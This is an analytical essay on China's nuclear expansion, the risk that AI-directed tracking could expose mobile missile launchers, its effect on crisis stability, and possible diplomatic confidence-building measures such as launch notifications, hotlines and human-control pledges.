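China's actions are consistent with a fear of losing its weapons in a first strike. Its stockpile has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to about 620. The Times counts about 320 new silos in the northern deserts. Kristensen and colleagues count 350, including new silos elsewhere.

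Estimates of China's warheads are uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues' estimate exceeds 600 only because they assume that China has made up to 160 warheads for its new silos. The US Defense Department expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, though it also reports that production has slowed. American forecasts have often been too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice the number the Defense Department later reported.

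China is also making more use of the sea. On 6 July 2026 one of its submarines fired what was probably a JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, the first test of that missile at its full range. From waters near China, a JL-2 could reach Alaska or Hawaii but not the rest of the United States. The Defense Department thinks China has replaced the JL-2 on its submarines with the longer-range JL-3. The test is therefore better evidence of a crew's ability to carry out a long-range launch than of a new threat to American cities.

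China's new silos, satellites and radars suggest a move towards launch on warning. But a missile cannot be launched within minutes if its warhead is in storage, and nearly all of China's warheads are. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that only about 24 were on missiles. China therefore seems to be building the option to launch on warning without yet relying on it.

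China's process for confirming an attack is a serious concern. The United States requires satellites and radars to detect an attack separately, but the Jamestown Foundation finds few signs that China does the same. Chinese researchers are more interested in using AI to merge data from all sensors into one assessment. This can correct for a fault in one sensor, but officers who see only the combined result cannot tell whether the satellites and radars agreed. An error in the software could also make a false alarm look well supported.

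A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical publications on AI found that the main worry in them was software missing something real, an emphasis American military analysts did not share. Some Chinese authors do take false alarms seriously. In 2021 an expert writing in the military's newspaper cited incidents from 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation. China keeps its launch procedures secret, so it may have safeguards that do not appear in its journals.

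China seems least likely to delegate launch authority. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* expects Xi to avoid giving officers advance permission to fire, partly because he appears not to trust them. He has removed several leaders of the missile force, and Kristensen and colleagues think these purges make it unlikely that China would even hand warheads over to the military in normal times.

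### Is AI the reason for the build-up?

China had other reasons to expand its arsenal. In 2013 the retired Chinese general Yao Yunzhu wrote that some Chinese critics wanted to drop China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because they feared American missile defences and conventional strikes on China's nuclear forces. Analysts also suggest that China wants to deter the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan, or to have an arsenal that suits a great power. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment adds that Xi's advisers now owe their positions largely to loyalty, so few are likely to question an expansion.

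The timing of China's nuclear buildup does not show whether fear of AI-directed search contributed to it. Analysts discovered China's three new silo fields in 2021, before most of the recent progress in AI. But Chinese experts were already writing in 2019 that AI could help an attacker find nuclear weapons. Bracken suggested in 2020 that the doubling of China's arsenal projected in an American forecast might reflect Beijing's understanding of AI-directed search, though he was not reporting anything Chinese leaders had said.

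The silos are mixed evidence of a fear of detection. A state that mainly feared being found would seem to gain little from hundreds of silos visible from space. But silos are a sensible precaution if its other launchers may soon be easier to find, because they force an attacker to use many warheads and are well suited to launch on warning.

It is hard to tell how much a state is reacting to the fear of being found and how much to the fear of missile defences, because their effects multiply. A state that wants ten warheads to reach their targets needs 100 if an attacker would destroy 90 per cent of them first. If missile defences would also stop half the survivors, it needs 200. If AI then raised the share destroyed before launch to 95 per cent, it would need 400. AI and missile defences would each have doubled the requirement, and a state worried about one would have more reason to worry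 about the other.

AI was probably one of several worries when China planned its silos, but not the main one. It may matter more to what China builds in the 2030s, since its planners can now see AI being used in other wars. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, cited AI-directed strikes in Iran as evidence that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

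### Is there similar evidence from other countries?

Evidence about Russia, North Korea and Pakistan is much weaker. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy shows concern about attacks that would prevent Russia from retaliating, but that concern long predates modern AI. No public survey of Russian military writing comparable to the Times review links Russia's nuclear decisions to AI.

North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. This suggests that Kim Jong Un fears an attempt to kill him, a fear that does not depend on whether AI can find launchers. North Korea's tunnels and Pakistan's reported movement of weapons in ordinary traffic are meant to avoid detection, but they are also useful against spies, aircraft and thieves.

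Bracken thought in 2020 that Pakistan and North Korea had been slow to recognise how much advances in tracking threatened their forces. This was one analyst's judgement and may now be out of date. If it is still right, the greatest danger may come when such a state has to improvise because it realises during a crisis that an enemy can see its launchers.

### Can a failed hunt still make a crisis worse?

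Bracken argues that the hunt for mobile missiles changes how leaders behave long before anyone fires. Launchers in their garages are easy targets, so a government that fears a search has a reason to send them out early. A rival that sees them leave may not know whether the government is protecting them or preparing to use them. The rival might then attack while it still knows where the launchers are, and other countries might put their own forces on alert. All of this could happen even if the search were not good enough for a disarming strike.

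Bracken writes that no country has ever sent its whole force of mobile missiles out of its peacetime bases. Governments might send out only a few launchers, or missiles without warheads, to show resolve or to persuade a more powerful country to intervene. Leaders would have to interpret these moves under great time pressure and without precedents to guide them.

A state that gets better at tracking another's forces may also expand its own arsenal. Bracken argues that in the 1960s and 1970s, the United States saw little point in buying more nuclear weapons once it could destroy every fixed target several times over. It could not reliably find moving targets. Better tracking would give planners new targets and a new argument for more weapons.

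Bracken (2026) goes further in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, arguing that AI already makes it possible to track and destroy moving targets. He compares this to car insurers whose phone apps record a customer's speed and routes and can tell a parent's driving from a teenager's. But drivers choose to install the app to get a discount, and a launcher crew can leave its phones behind. The argument about crises is stronger than the claim about tracking because it depends only on what leaders fear. Its main weakness is the lack of cases. Russia regularly sends some launchers out on exercises without causing a crisis, so dispersal is not always alarming.

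Better sensors can also reassure. Suppose American officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is preparing to attack. A rival preparing to attack would have its launchers out of their garages 90 per cent of the time, and one that was not would have them out only 10 per cent of the time. If satellites showed the launchers in their garages, the officials' estimate would fall to about 3 per cent. If the launchers were out, it would rise to about 69 per cent. The satellites could therefore calm a crisis if the rival had kept its launchers in their garages, but worsen it if the rival had dispersed them out of fear.

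AI might also reduce false alarms in early warning. Some Chinese experts cited by China Brief expect it to screen data faster, distinguish real warnings from false ones and leave leaders more time to decide. Others warn that there is little realistic data to train it on and that an enemy could deceive it.

Whether sensing reassures nuclear-armed states depends largely on what the sensors observe. A satellite that confirms no missile is coming protects its owner without exposing anyone's weapons. A satellite that confirms a rival's launchers are in their garages also reveals where they are, so the observer may feel safer while the rival feels less safe.

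### Could diplomacy reduce the fear?

On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing the risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply, and the three leaders gave no timetable.

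Previous talks did not last. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States ended its talks with Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Xi gave one modest sign of movement in Shenzhen when he did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts in their own arsenals.

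The United States and China have a separate dialogue on AI. A September summit in Washington produced no formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for a line to report incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In November the two countries planned to share methods of testing AI and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes these as voluntary confidence-building measures, with no means of enforcing or verifying them.

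| Measure | Have governments tried it? | Could others check compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of missile tests | Yes | Yes, because satellites detect launches |
| Notice of launcher exercises | Yes, under a US–Soviet treaty | Partly, from satellite images |
| Crisis hotlines | Yes, with mixed results | Only by whether someone answers |
| Human control of nuclear use | Yes, as a US–China pledge | Hardly |
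| Limits on tracking | No public agreement | Hardly |

Notifying other states before a missile launch is the most practical of these measures. In September 2024 China told the United States, France and others before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific, though it did not tell Japan or the Philippines. The warning must also reach the right people. Norway had told Russia about its 1995 research rocket, but the message did not get to the radar crews.

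Notice of launcher exercises would address Bracken's concern more directly. The 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to announce exercises in which mobile launchers dispersed from their bases. A new agreement could require states to give the date and the number of launchers, but not their routes. It would help less in a real crisis, when a government might not want to announce that it was hiding its weapons.

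A hotline could help explain an accident, but only if officials use it. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for a military line dedicated to AI incidents. But in February 2023, Chinese officials did not answer American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officials wait for their top leaders to agree on a response, which can take days. That would be too slow during a missile alert, because a long-range missile arrives in half an hour.

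Jiang also wants the two countries to ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own and to agree on what "meaningful human control" means. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that only people be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on those systems. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas. After such an attack, investigators might struggle to prove whether a person had ordered it.

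In 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had extended this idea to military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such promises may reduce the risk of an automated launch, but they do little about the fear of being found, because a president could order a disarming strike after reviewing an AI-generated target list for 90 seconds and still keep the promise.

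Limits on tracking would directly address the fear of being found, but they would be the hardest to verify. Governments can count satellites and could monitor keep-out zones around them, but they cannot see whether analysts are using the images to look for tanks or nuclear launchers. Much of the improvement in tracking may come from software in secret data centres. The United States also wants to track North Korean missiles and conventional forces, so it has strong reasons to refuse such limits.

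A promise not to let nuclear missiles receive new target positions in flight might be easier to check, at least during tests. The START treaty required both sides to share most of the data that their missiles transmitted in test flights. A similar rule could make it harder to secretly develop a missile that receives new targets in flight, though a government could still test the receiver on another vehicle. The United States might find this promise relatively easy to make, because its nuclear missiles do not have such receivers now.
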